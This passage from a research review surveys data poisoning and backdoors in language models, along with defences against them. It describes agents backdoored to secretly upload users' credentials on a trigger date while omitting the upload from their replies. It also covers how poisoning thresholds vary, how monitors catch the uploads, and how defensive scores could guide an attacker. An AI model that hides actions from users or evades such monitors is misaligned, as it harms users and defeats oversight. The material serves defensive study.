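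### How long the backdoors lasted

Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to almost zero after 100,000 harmless examples. Training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster, but a defender would have to know what that behaviour was. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the German backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

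None of the 72 pretrained models went through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues therefore do not claim to have shown that the attack would survive in a finished product, and they describe earlier research on the question as inconclusive. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

Writing gibberish, switching language and answering a request the model would normally refuse are narrow behaviours that are easy to recognise in a single response. None of these experiments tested whether poisoning could change a standard of judgment, such as what a grader counts as a good story.

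### A backdoor that needed at least 750 examples

A more complicated backdoor took many more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (September 2026) trained agents that carry out software tasks by running commands on a user's computer. When the date in the system prompt was in 2026, the agents ran the correct command and also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. In the main tests, they did this for at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger date.

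The agents never mentioned the upload in their replies. The original model, when shown the same upload in a conversation, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. Some of the agents also went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for not mentioning the upload, but those trained by fine-tuning alone also never mentioned it in the main tests. The researchers made each poisoned example by adding the upload to an ordinary conversation and leaving the agent's reply unchanged, so the model learned from replies that did not mention it.

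To find out how many poisoned examples a backdoor attack needed, one study trained Qwen3-4B 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. The backdoor counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when poison made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

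The poisoning rate was a poor predictor of whether training would install the backdoor. It did so in 22 of 48 runs with 25% to 35% poison, but in only 6 of 17 with 35% to 45%. The number of poisoned examples did not determine the outcome either. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, differing only in their random seeds, had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell which models had learned the backdoor.

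The benign examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many of them as poisoned examples, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor uploaded credentials in no more than 2% of conversations without the trigger date. When there were more poisoned examples than benign ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. Many of the others uploaded credentials so often that ordinary testing would have exposed them.

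The attacker in this study publishes the model and controls all of its training data, so they can easily supply 1,000 poisoned examples. Reaching that threshold is harder for someone who can only slip examples into another developer's dataset.

Pallakonda and colleagues also built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A classifier with 66 million parameters first rates the command without using the conversation. If it rates the command as critical, a larger model uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request justifies the command. The monitor caught all 3,181 malicious uploads and wrongly flagged 1.73% of 6,826 legitimate commands. The classifier alone also caught every malicious upload but wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate commands.

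The detection rate is weak evidence about other attacks, because all 3,181 uploads used the same command. The false-positive rate is more informative because the legitimate commands varied. The checks added about half a second per command on average.

Another method, which needs only the model's weights, is to run the model at a very high temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random. The poisoned models then tried the upload in 2% to 4% of conversations without the trigger date, while models trained only on the benign examples never did so in 12,000 attempts. However, the researchers already knew which command to search for, and a real defender would not.

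### Why the thresholds differ

In *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), ten poisoned examples among about 1,000 were enough for an attack meant to make a model mention something in particular, such as a year or a country, whenever it writes a poem from a title. The task itself acts as the cue, with no trigger phrase. In each model's most vulnerable configuration, 11 of 12 open models did this more than 70% of the time, although the average over all models and configurations was 39%.

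| Experiment | Behaviour | Measure of success | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Writing gibberish after a phrase | Perplexity rises by over 50 | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Answering harmful requests after a phrase | 80% of cases | About 30, from the formula |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answering in German after a phrase | 80% of cases | 50 to 90 |
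| Pallakonda and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Uploading credentials when the year is 2026 | 90% of cases | At least 750 |
| Sun and colleagues, 11 open models | Mentioning a chosen thing in poems | 70% of cases, best configuration | 10 |

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, can change the threshold considerably. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the lowest learning rate they tried and 20 at the highest, which was 16 times as high. This ordinary setting mattered far more than a hundredfold increase in clean data. But it probably doesn't explain the high threshold for uploading credentials, because that experiment used a nominally higher learning rate than the Llama experiment did.

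The number of updates that contain poison may matter too. Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on data that included poisoned examples, in which the text switched to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But when each batch (the examples used for a single update) contained more poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

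That explanation is also incomplete. With 3,181 benign examples, Pallakonda and colleagues made at least 200 updates in each run. Once the data included a few hundred poisoned examples, most updates would have contained at least one, yet no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded.

The difference between the two behaviours is the most likely reason for the gap. To upload credentials, the model had to learn an exact command and run it only when the date was in 2026, in conversations otherwise identical to benign ones. The Llama model could already answer requests and only had to learn to do so after a distinctive phrase. Still, nobody has compared these two behaviours under the same training conditions.

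The poem attack also used no clean examples from the poem-writing task among its 1,000, so the ten poisoned examples were the only ones that trained the model on that task. The model saw each of them six times. The success rate roughly doubled when the poisoned examples mentioned the chosen thing five times instead of once. A count of poisoned examples therefore doesn't fully measure what the attack requires, because it leaves out how strongly each example demonstrates the behaviour.

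Sun and colleagues found an even larger difference between training methods. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 4.7% when they trained all of the model's weights. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the effect of the poison. However, they used a learning rate ten times lower for full training, which may explain some of the difference.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

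Clean data can also make a fixed amount of poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (November 2026) reported several backdoors that appeared only when they added clean examples. One experiment used the old bird names that can make a model answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The researchers attached a particular user name to 600 requests answered with old bird names. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on these alone made 8% of its answers to that user sound nineteenth-century. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised this to 72%. Answers to other users rarely changed.

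In a second experiment, a model instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for one user, none containing German words. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered that user in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered the first user in German 72% of the time. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of updates still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change.

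Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression that predicts the unwanted trait as a × task + b × trigger, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every poisoned example contains the task, the trigger and the trait, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit the data. They propose that a penalty on large weights then gives the task most of that total. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, which forces a towards 0 and b towards 1. The trigger alone then produces the trait in unrelated conversations.

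The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones for this to work. Unrelated instruction data weakened the German backdoor. The number of poisoned examples also mattered. Cutting the old bird names from 600 to 100 while keeping the total the same reduced the effect on a Gemma model from 77.3% to 7.7%.

A developer who tested a suspect batch of data by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that would appear in the full mixture. The same mechanism may operate in the agents that upload credentials, where benign conversations taught the model that the date mattered. Adding more refusals in the Llama experiment might also have tied the harmful answers more closely to the trigger instead of counteracting them, but nobody has tested this.

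### Learned features and the strength of the trigger

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a theory of why a small share of poisoned examples can be enough. They study a model that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker takes a share p of the examples in one class, adds a trigger pattern of strength s (in an image, this would be its visibility), and gives them the other class's label. Seddik and Seddik examine how strong the trigger must be for the attack to reach a given success rate.

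A linear classifier scores an input by a weighted sum of its features. If a fraction p of the training examples are poisoned with a trigger of size s, training shifts the weights in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to p × s. Adding the trigger to a new input moves it a distance s in that direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to p × s². To keep this change constant as p falls, s must grow in proportion to p^(−1/2).

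The researchers then add a simple learned feature, the square of the input's position along one direction. If training has aligned that direction with the trigger, the poison gives the feature a weight proportional to p × s². The feature's value is about s² for a new input with the trigger, so the input's score changes by an amount proportional to p × s⁴. The necessary trigger strength, s, now grows only as p^(−1/4).

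If the attacker cuts the share of poison by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear classifier but only about 3.2 times as strong for the model with the learned feature. For a factor of 10,000, the figures are 100 and ten. A small amount of poison barely affects either model's accuracy on clean inputs.

Simulations based on the statistics of three image datasets matched both exponents. With 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1, the attack on the model of handwritten digits succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it. Neural networks that learned their own features could also be attacked with weaker triggers than networks with fixed features. In the main theory, though, Seddik and Seddik set the feature to align with the trigger. When training determined the direction instead, the alignment reached 60% to 95% of its maximum.

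They present the theory as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents in pretraining. It helps explain why so little poison can work, but it does not predict a constant count. If the number of poisoned documents stays at 250 while the clean data grow a hundredfold, p falls a hundredfold and the trigger would need to be 3.2 times as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size, so s was fixed. The theory then requires a fixed share of poison, which means the count should grow in proportion to the dataset. One reason for the mismatch may be that the theory assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data, whereas a language model learns through a series of updates and can pick up the backdoor from the few that contain the trigger.

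## Training methods that limit the influence of each example

If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, adding clean data on other subjects does little to protect a model. A developer can instead limit how much each example influences the model. Some methods change the loss so that risky preference pairs count for less. Others provide a certificate, which is a proof that an attacker who controls at most r examples cannot change the result.

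### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

In log-linear DPO, both attackers and developers can calculate in advance how far flipping each label would shift the training gradient. The size of the shift is the same whichever response the label favours, so a developer doesn't need to know which labels have been flipped. Yang, Xu and Lai, who had earlier worked out how an attacker should choose flips, use this calculation for defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026).

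Their method, Trim-K, ranks the N pairs by the size of the shift, removes the top K, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest:

loss = average of −log σ(gap) over the N − K remaining pairs

Here the gap is DPO's implied reward for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and K is the largest number of flips the developer wants to withstand. A gentler version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every pair but gives the top K smaller weights, with the smallest on the pair ranked first. Both versions act on the pairs whose responses differ most, because a false label there would do the most harm, and neither tries to identify which labels are false.

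The guarantee limits how far the training gradient can be from the gradient of ordinary DPO on clean data:

gradient error ≤ (Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

S is the sum of the K largest shifts, and δ is the largest shift among the remaining pairs. The first term covers what the model loses when honest pairs are removed, and the second covers flips among the pairs that stay. The bound holds for any set of up to K flips. If training also stays close enough to its starting point, the bound limits how far the finished model can be from a clean one.

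The bound that a developer can calculate is never tighter than the equivalent bound for ordinary DPO, because even with no defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N, which is already part of the first term. A sharper version of the theorem uses the actual effect of removing the pairs, which may be much smaller, but calculating that effect requires clean labels.

### Results against ordinary DPO

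Yang and colleagues flipped the labels on 48,000 of 160,000 pairs (30%) and gave the defence the correct value of K. They trained only 384 weights on the outputs of a small frozen language model. The table shows the KL divergence between each method's choices among 100 candidate responses and those of a model trained on clean data (zero means identical). The "pull" is a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values.

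| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-ranked pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with the pull | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with the pull | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO, an earlier method for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO, an earlier method for noisy data | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

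Trim-K did best in the second column because the attacker flipped exactly the pairs Trim-K removes. The targeted attacker chose flips that would push the model towards the opposite of what it should learn, and only 42% of those flips were among the removed pairs. Against this attacker, Trim-K did worse than ordinary DPO because it discarded many unflipped pairs and kept most of the flipped ones.

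Adding the pull helped much more against the targeted attack, but mainly by keeping the model near its starting point. With both trimming and the pull, the final weights were 21.2 units from the clean model's. The starting weights were about 20 units from the clean model's, which follows from how the researchers constructed the attacker's target. By this measure, the defence stopped the attack from reversing the model's preferences but preserved little of what the honest labels would have taught it.

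The last two rows show the risk of treating poison as random noise. rDPO corrects for a known rate of random errors and did so very well, but under the targeted attack its model ended almost four times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO's. Dr.DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly, and under attack those may be the unpoisoned ones.

The defences were less useful when the attacker controlled fewer labels. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of targeted flips from 5% to 30%, using 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets and a different measure of distance. At 30%, Trim-K with the pull ended 0.030 to 0.071 from the clean model, compared with 0.071 to 0.120 for ordinary DPO. The pull alone did almost as well as the combination. At 5% (300 flips), the defended models were further from the clean model (0.024 to 0.039) than the undefended ones (0.010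 to 0.015), so the defence changed the model more than the attack did.

A real developer would also have to guess K. If K is smaller than the number of flips, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too large, the method needlessly discards unflipped pairs. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the researchers used a clean model to choose the best K for trimming without the pull. In eight of nine runs, the best choice was to remove nothing.

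### Limiting how certain a label can make the model

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, published in October, take a different approach. They assume that any label might be wrong with a probability of up to ρ, and train the model to do well in the worst case. When the gap is positive, the worst-case loss is

(1 − ρ) × [−log σ(gap)] + ρ × [−log σ(−gap)] = −log σ(gap) + ρ × gap

When the gap is negative, the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label, and the new loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. For a single pair, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but the new loss is lowest at a gap of ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.20 when ρ is 0.1. At that point the model assigns a 90% probability to the label being right, and the pair no longer contributes to the training update.

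Nine of the ten comparisons between a frank and a flattering style favoured the frank one. For these ten comparisons, the table gives the best-fitting gap under each loss, which shows how the choice of loss affects an attack.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary loss | TPO's loss with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.41 | −0.16 |

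With this loss, the first flip moves the gap by 0.51 instead of 0.81, and the model never becomes as confident in either direction. But in this simple case, the attacker still needs four flips to cancel the preference and five to reverse it.

The full TPO method also prepares a model for new kinds of prompts and new mixtures of users, but Jian and Yang turned those parts off in their poisoning tests. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model to continue the openings of short social-media posts. In the honest labels, the preferred continuation was the one that scored higher on a mixture of emotions, mostly fear. The attacker flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, either at random or on the pairs with the clearest difference in score.

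Every method became less accurate as the share of flipped labels rose. Against random flips, rDPO did best, as it had in the other study, and TPO generally beat ordinary DPO. When the attacker flipped the clearest pairs, Dr.DPO did well at low rates and TPO did best at higher ones. Jian and Yang suggest that the penalty on large gaps keeps the model from becoming overconfident in false labels.

These attackers are far stronger than someone who controls two pairs. The smallest attack in either set of Trim-K experiments used 300 flips, and the main attack used 48,000. Two flips in a set of 15 pairs would be a rate of 13%, but neither paper tested a set that small. Nor did either paper test an attack on one narrow subject, such as the two flipped pairs about home addresses. Such an attack would barely change the averages that both papers used to measure results.

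### Certificates from a vote

Adversarial training made small regression models harder to mislead, but it offers no guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) builds on a method that provides one. The developer divides the examples into separate groups, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote of the models. Each example belongs to only one group, so adding or removing an example can change at most one vote.

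The same reasoning works for prompts. Suppose a developer has 15 demonstrations of how to handle sensitive requests. The developer splits them into five groups of three and puts each group in a separate prompt with the same new request. The model refuses four times and complies once, so the system refuses.

If one of the 15 demonstrations is poisoned, it can have changed at most one of the five answers. Without the poison, the vote would still have been for refusing, by 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. Two poisoned demonstrations in different groups could have changed two answers, and the vote without them might have been 3–2 for complying. The certificate for this answer therefore covers one poisoned demonstration but not two.

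The proof holds no matter how the attacker wrote the demonstration or how much they know about the system. It also covers backdoors, because the model could have learned to respond to the trigger only from the prompt containing the poisoned demonstration. But it shows only that the poisoned demonstration did not determine the answer. The answer can still be bad, because the model can make the same mistake with all four unpoisoned groups.

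The developer has to assign examples to groups in a way that the attacker cannot influence. In Wang and colleagues' version, an example's content determines its group, so replacing one example can alter two groups and change two votes. Assigning groups by position in the list avoids this. If one person wrote several demonstrations, putting them all in the same group limits that person to one vote. This protects against sabotage more strongly than taking a median of annotators' preferences.

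The model must also always give the same answer to the same prompt, and the answers must be easy to count. Voting works for deciding whether to refuse or which of two responses is better, but not for combining five different essays.

### What the vote costs

Each voter is trained on only three of the 15 examples. With more groups, the vote can withstand more poisoned examples, but each group has fewer examples to learn from. The table shows this tradeoff for the best case, a unanimous vote.

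| Groups | Examples in each | Poisoned examples that a unanimous vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | 1 | 7 |

Small groups may not represent the full set. If three of the 15 demonstrations show refusals, a random group of three has a 48% chance of containing none. Such groups could distort the vote even without an attacker, since *In-Context Fixation* found that accuracy collapsed when every demonstration in a prompt had the same label. But the largest Llama-2 model answered safely with a single unrelated demonstration, so some models may need very few examples to follow standards they already have. They would presumably do worse with an unfamiliar standard that takes all 15 examples to explain.

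Wang and colleagues tested voting only on images, so their results don't show how well it would work on prompts that specify a model's values. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the basic method gave a correct answer that 10 poisoned images could not change in just over 46% of test cases. For 20 poisoned images, the figure was about 34%.

Their own version uses overlapping groups, so that each example reaches several voters. The attacker gains nothing by influencing any of those voters that are already wrong, and the proof can account for this. This raised the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a guarantee by up to 3.9 percentage points.

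### Certificates for ordinary training

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) keep all the examples in one training run. For every weight, they track an interval that contains every value the weight could have reached if an attacker had altered up to n examples in each batch. At each training step, they widen the interval to include the largest and smallest updates the attacker could have caused. When training ends, they look for the worst behaviour that any weights within the intervals could produce. If that behaviour is acceptable, no attack of the assumed size could have succeeded.

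When the attacker can add arbitrary examples, the method also requires clipping, which caps the size of each example's gradient. Otherwise, one example could move the weights by any amount.

Small sets are difficult to certify this way because each example makes up a large share of its batch. Suppose clipping keeps each example's gradient for a certain weight between −1 and 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and each batch has ten examples. Altering one example can move the average gradient anywhere within a range of 0.2, so the weight's interval widens by at least 0.02 at every step. After 100 steps, it is at least 2 wide. With 1,000 examples in each batch, the minimum width after 100 steps would be 0.02, but a developer with only 15 examples cannot make batches that large.

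The intervals also tend to be wider than necessary, for two reasons. The method picks the n worst examples separately for each weight, although no single attack is likely to be the worst for all of them, and an interval never shrinks once it has widened. Sosnin and colleagues demonstrated the method on tasks such as predicting energy use and classifying medical images, and a language model with billions of weights would be much harder.

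### Attackers who watch the model learn

The other certificates here assume that the attacker prepares all the poison in advance. But a user who rates a chatbot's answers may see how the model changes after each update and adjust the next false rating accordingly. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) certify some simple learning methods against this kind of attacker. They assume that each new data point is poisoned with a fixed probability and that the attacker can see everything the model has learned so far. They then calculate an upper limit on the long-run average loss that any such attacker could cause.

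In one test, the researchers trained a very simple reward model on HelpSteer, a public dataset of responses rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. BERT, a language model from 2018, turned each prompt and response into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to 30 features. Training adjusted only a constant and the weights on those features. The model learned from individual ratings, not preference pairs.

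Each update moved the weights towards the new rating and shrank them slightly, so the effect of any old rating, poisoned or honest, gradually faded. The certificate depended on the learning rate and the amount of shrinking, so Bose and colleagues could use it to choose settings that limited the effect of an attack. Settings with weaker certificates were also more vulnerable to actual attacks.

This certificate bounds the average loss when a given fraction of the data is poisoned. Unlike the vote, it does not guarantee any particular answer or give the number of poisoned examples the model can withstand. A model could stay within the bound and still be wrong about one rare subject. The researchers leave deep networks trained on human feedback to future work.

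### When one pair is the only evidence

None of these methods can recover a standard that the honest examples do not contain. Suppose only one pair in the set shows a response revealing someone's home address. Trim-K will either remove this pair, so the model learns nothing from it, or keep it with whatever label it has. TPO's loss will stop the model from becoming more than 90% certain of the label, but if the label is false, the model can still become 90% certain of the wrong standard.

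When five models trained on separate groups of examples vote, only one of them has been trained on the pair. The other four behave as the model already did, so the pair cannot decide the answer even if its label is honest. Any certificate against one poisoned example has this consequence, because it proves that no single example, poisoned or honest, can change the answer.

The set needs at least three examples relevant to a new standard for that standard to survive one false label, so that two correct labels can outvote the false one. A vote among five groups needs more examples. If the model already tends to reveal the address, at least three groups must each contain a correctly labelled example against revealing it, or four if the attacker can alter one of them.

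## Screening the examples and testing the trained model

A person who reads the only pair about home addresses can usually tell whether its label is honest, which no training method can determine. Reading every pair is practical when the set is small. At five minutes a pair, one person could read a set of 15 in an hour and a quarter, while the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF would take 13,400 hours.

### Reading, tracing and relabelling

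The reviewer needs to consider the examples together as well as separately, because facts that are harmless one by one can add up to a persona. The developer can also record who wrote each example, who labelled it and whether anyone has changed it since. This would expose an edit to a shared prompt library, because the text would no longer match the approved version. The record can't show that the original author was honest, but if one example turns out to be poisoned, the developer can use it to find others from the same person.

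Having a second person label every pair, without seeing the first label, exposes some flips, and how many depends on how clearly one response is better. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves a limit on how well anyone can tell from a single label whether it was flipped. If honest and flipped labels are equally likely, the chance of error is at least 1/(1 + e^gap), even when the true reward gap between the responses is known. The table compares this limit with what a second label adds, assuming that honest annotators choose independently and follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

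| True reward gap | Honest annotators who pick the better response | Lowest possible error from one label | Flips that a second label contradicts | Honest labels that a second label contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 40% | 52% | 48% |
| 2.20 | 90% | 10% | 82% | 18% |
| 4.60 | 99% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

In a set of 15 pairs with gaps of 2.20 and one flipped label, the second labels would probably expose the flip but also contradict two or three honest labels. More labels could settle these disagreements. A majority of five honest annotators would be right 99% of the time at a gap of 2.20, but only 68% of the time at a gap of 0.41. Relabelling is therefore least reliable where people are almost evenly split, which is also where an attacker needs the fewest flips to change the outcome.

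Luo and colleagues also offer an automatic check, a version of DPO that gives each pair a weight between 1 (keep the label) and 0 (reverse it). It lowers the weight when the model being trained strongly contradicts the label. When they fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, its win rate did not fall as the share of flips grew. But the method starts from an ordinary DPO fit, and the proof that it finds the flips requires this first fit to point in the right direction. If both pairs about home addresses have false labels, the first fit will match those labels and both pairs will keep their full weight.

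### Leaving examples out

Leave-one-out screening removes one example at a time, retrains the model, and records what changes. Suppose a set has ten preference pairs. Eight compare a frank answer with a flattering one, and the annotators preferred the frank answer in seven of them. The other two compare an answer that reveals a home address with one that keeps it private, and an attacker has flipped both labels. The responses are otherwise equally good, and training uses the same mild penalty on each weight as the earlier address example.

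| Left out | Weight on frankness | Weight on revealing an address |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.76 | 2.13 |
| One pair that favours frankness | 1.61 | 2.13 |
| The pair that favours flattery | 3.08 | 2.13 |
| One address pair | 1.76 | 1.63 |
| Both address pairs | 1.76 | 0 |

The pair that favours flattery has the largest effect of any single pair, 1.32, although it may record an honest opinion. Leaving out either address pair changes the weight by only 0.50, because the other still supports the false standard. Leaving out both changes it by 2.13, more than twice the sum of their separate effects. A developer who re-examined only the most influential pair would therefore miss the poisoned address pairs.

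Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, call such influence joint, because it appears when examples are removed together, and masked, because each example looks unimportant alone. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give an exact formula for duplicated examples in linear regression:

effect of removing all c copies ÷ effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

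Here h is the leverage of one copy, which measures how much that copy's label determines the model's prediction for it. In a large set with many similar examples, h is close to zero and removing two copies has about twice the effect of removing one. If h is 0.4, removing both has six times the effect. Masking is therefore worst in small sets and on subjects with few examples.

One remedy is to remove the most influential example, retrain and score the rest again. In the ten-pair set, this would remove the flattery pair first and an address pair second. The remaining address pair would then have an effect of 1.63, larger than any in the first round. Hu and colleagues found that rescoring also helped with classification and small neural networks. Rescoring can still fail, because if the first choice is wrong, the method never puts that example back. Konrad and Kuschnig give a case with five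 data points in which the most influential single point is not in the most influential group of three.

With very small sets, a developer can avoid the problem by testing every pair of examples. Ten examples form 45 pairs and 15 form 105, but 1,000 form almost half a million. Testing every group of more than two examples soon becomes impossible as the groups get larger. Konrad and Kuschnig estimate that checking every group of ten among 100 data points would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group. Their algorithm finds the most influential group exactly without this search, but only for a single regression coefficient.

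If the records show who supplied each example, the developer can also leave out one person's examples at a time. This would expose both address pairs at once if the same annotator had labelled them. If the examples are in a prompt, each test only requires running the prompt again. Fine-tuning takes more compute, and its results vary from run to run, so the developer would have to repeat each test to separate an example's effect from chance.

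*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a fast approximation, suited to large sets of comparisons, to public leaderboards that rank models with the Bradley–Terry formula. The method estimates which few votes matter most to the ranking, removes them and refits the scores exactly, so any change it reports is real, but it can miss others. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model came first. Checking about 50,000 comparisons took under three minutes on a laptop. A developer can use the results to decide which votes to check first, but they don't show that anyone cast those votes dishonestly, since the order of two closely matched models will always depend on a few votes.

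### Influence functions on preference data

An influence function estimates the effect of an example without retraining. It measures how quickly the trained model would change if that example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use one to calculate how each preference pair affects a reward model's errors on a small trusted set:

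influence = −(gradient of the loss on the trusted pairs) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on this pair)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. A positive result means giving the pair more weight in training would increase errors on the trusted set. H is far too large to calculate for a language model, so Min and colleagues approximate it and compress the gradients. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds.

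They tested the method on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a reward model built from Llama-3-8B. In one experiment they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. A flipped pair had a higher influence score than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71.1% of the time for sycophancy, where guessing would give 50%. Other scoring methods, such as measuring how unusual a pair was, reached about 60%.

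If the same rates held in a set of 15 pairs with one flipped label, about three honest pairs would score higher than the flipped pair for length, and about four for sycophancy. A person could reread the top five or six. In a set of 1,000, between 200 and 300 honest pairs would score higher.

The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 highest-scoring pairs in the original dataset to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Influence functions have also found flipped labels in image datasets, though *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports that the separation was less clear on chest X-rays than on handwritten digits.

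The trusted set determines what the method can find. To find length bias, Min and colleagues used trusted pairs in which the better answer was short, so they had to suspect the bias beforehand. About 50 trusted pairs were enough, but when the pairs came from a different dataset, the detection rate fell from 80% to 62%. A developer looking for poison about home addresses would need trusted pairs about home addresses, and could train on those instead.

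These results also come from hundreds of flips that shared one bias, rather than one or two chosen by an adversary. Influence scores treat each pair separately, so they can miss two pairs that support each other. Hu and colleagues show that, in linear regression, influence scores also understate the effect of removing an example by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage. The error is therefore largest for high-leverage examples, which matter most in a small set.

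### Removing pairs by their features

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the reward model's internal states to identify suspect preference pairs. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each internal state as a combination of a few features out of 16,384. From the features that differ most between chosen and rejected responses, they keep 32 that GPT-4o rates as clearly about safety. A pair scores higher when its chosen response shows the safe features more strongly, and the unsafe ones less strongly, than its rejected response. A low score suggests that the label favours the less safe response.

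The table shows how two reward models, trained on about 102,000 pairs, scored on a safety test after different changes to the data.

| Change to the training data | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 94.86 |
| Remove 4% at random | 92.97 | 94.32 |
| Remove 4%, chosen by reward gap | 92.84 | 94.46 |
| Remove the 4% with the lowest SAFER scores | 94.20 | 96.46 |
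| Flip 0.5% at random | 93.24 | 94.73 |
| Flip the 0.5% with the highest SAFER scores | 83.11 | 86.89 |

Removing about 4,100 low-scoring pairs raised the safety score by 1.9 and 1.6 points without lowering the score for ordinary chat. Removing more brought no further gain. Flipping the labels on about 510 high-scoring pairs lowered the safety score by far more than the removal had raised it, and again the chat score hardly changed. An attacker with access to the same features could therefore use the scores to choose which labels to flip.

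The removal test used the ordinary errors in the data, not planted flips, but SAFER would probably catch the flips in the last row. Swapping a pair's responses reverses the sign of its score, so the highest-scoring pairs would become the lowest-scoring. But SAFER would find only poison related to the chosen features, and someone has to decide which features matter. The features also need relevant training data. When Shi and colleagues skipped the stage that tuned the autoencoder on safety data, removing 4% of the pairs lowered the smaller model's safety score to 90.27.

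### Working out the trigger after training

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found poison that survived 11 defences applied to the data. They recommend adding white-box methods, which examine the model's internals, and audits of the trained model.

An audit is harder when the developer doesn't know what activates the unwanted behaviour. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko asks whether an attacker could plant a trigger rule that defenders could never work out, just as nobody can forge a digital signature without the key. The answer is no for ordinary trigger backdoors, where the model learns the rule only from how the poisoned examples' labels or responses differ when the trigger is present.

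The attack succeeds only if training produces a model that misbehaves on inputs with the trigger and behaves normally on the rest. Such a model is a classifier for the trigger rule. A defender with the same number of inputs, each correctly marked as containing the trigger or not, could run the same training and get an equally accurate classifier. If the rule is too complex to learn from those examples, the attacker's model can't learn it either.

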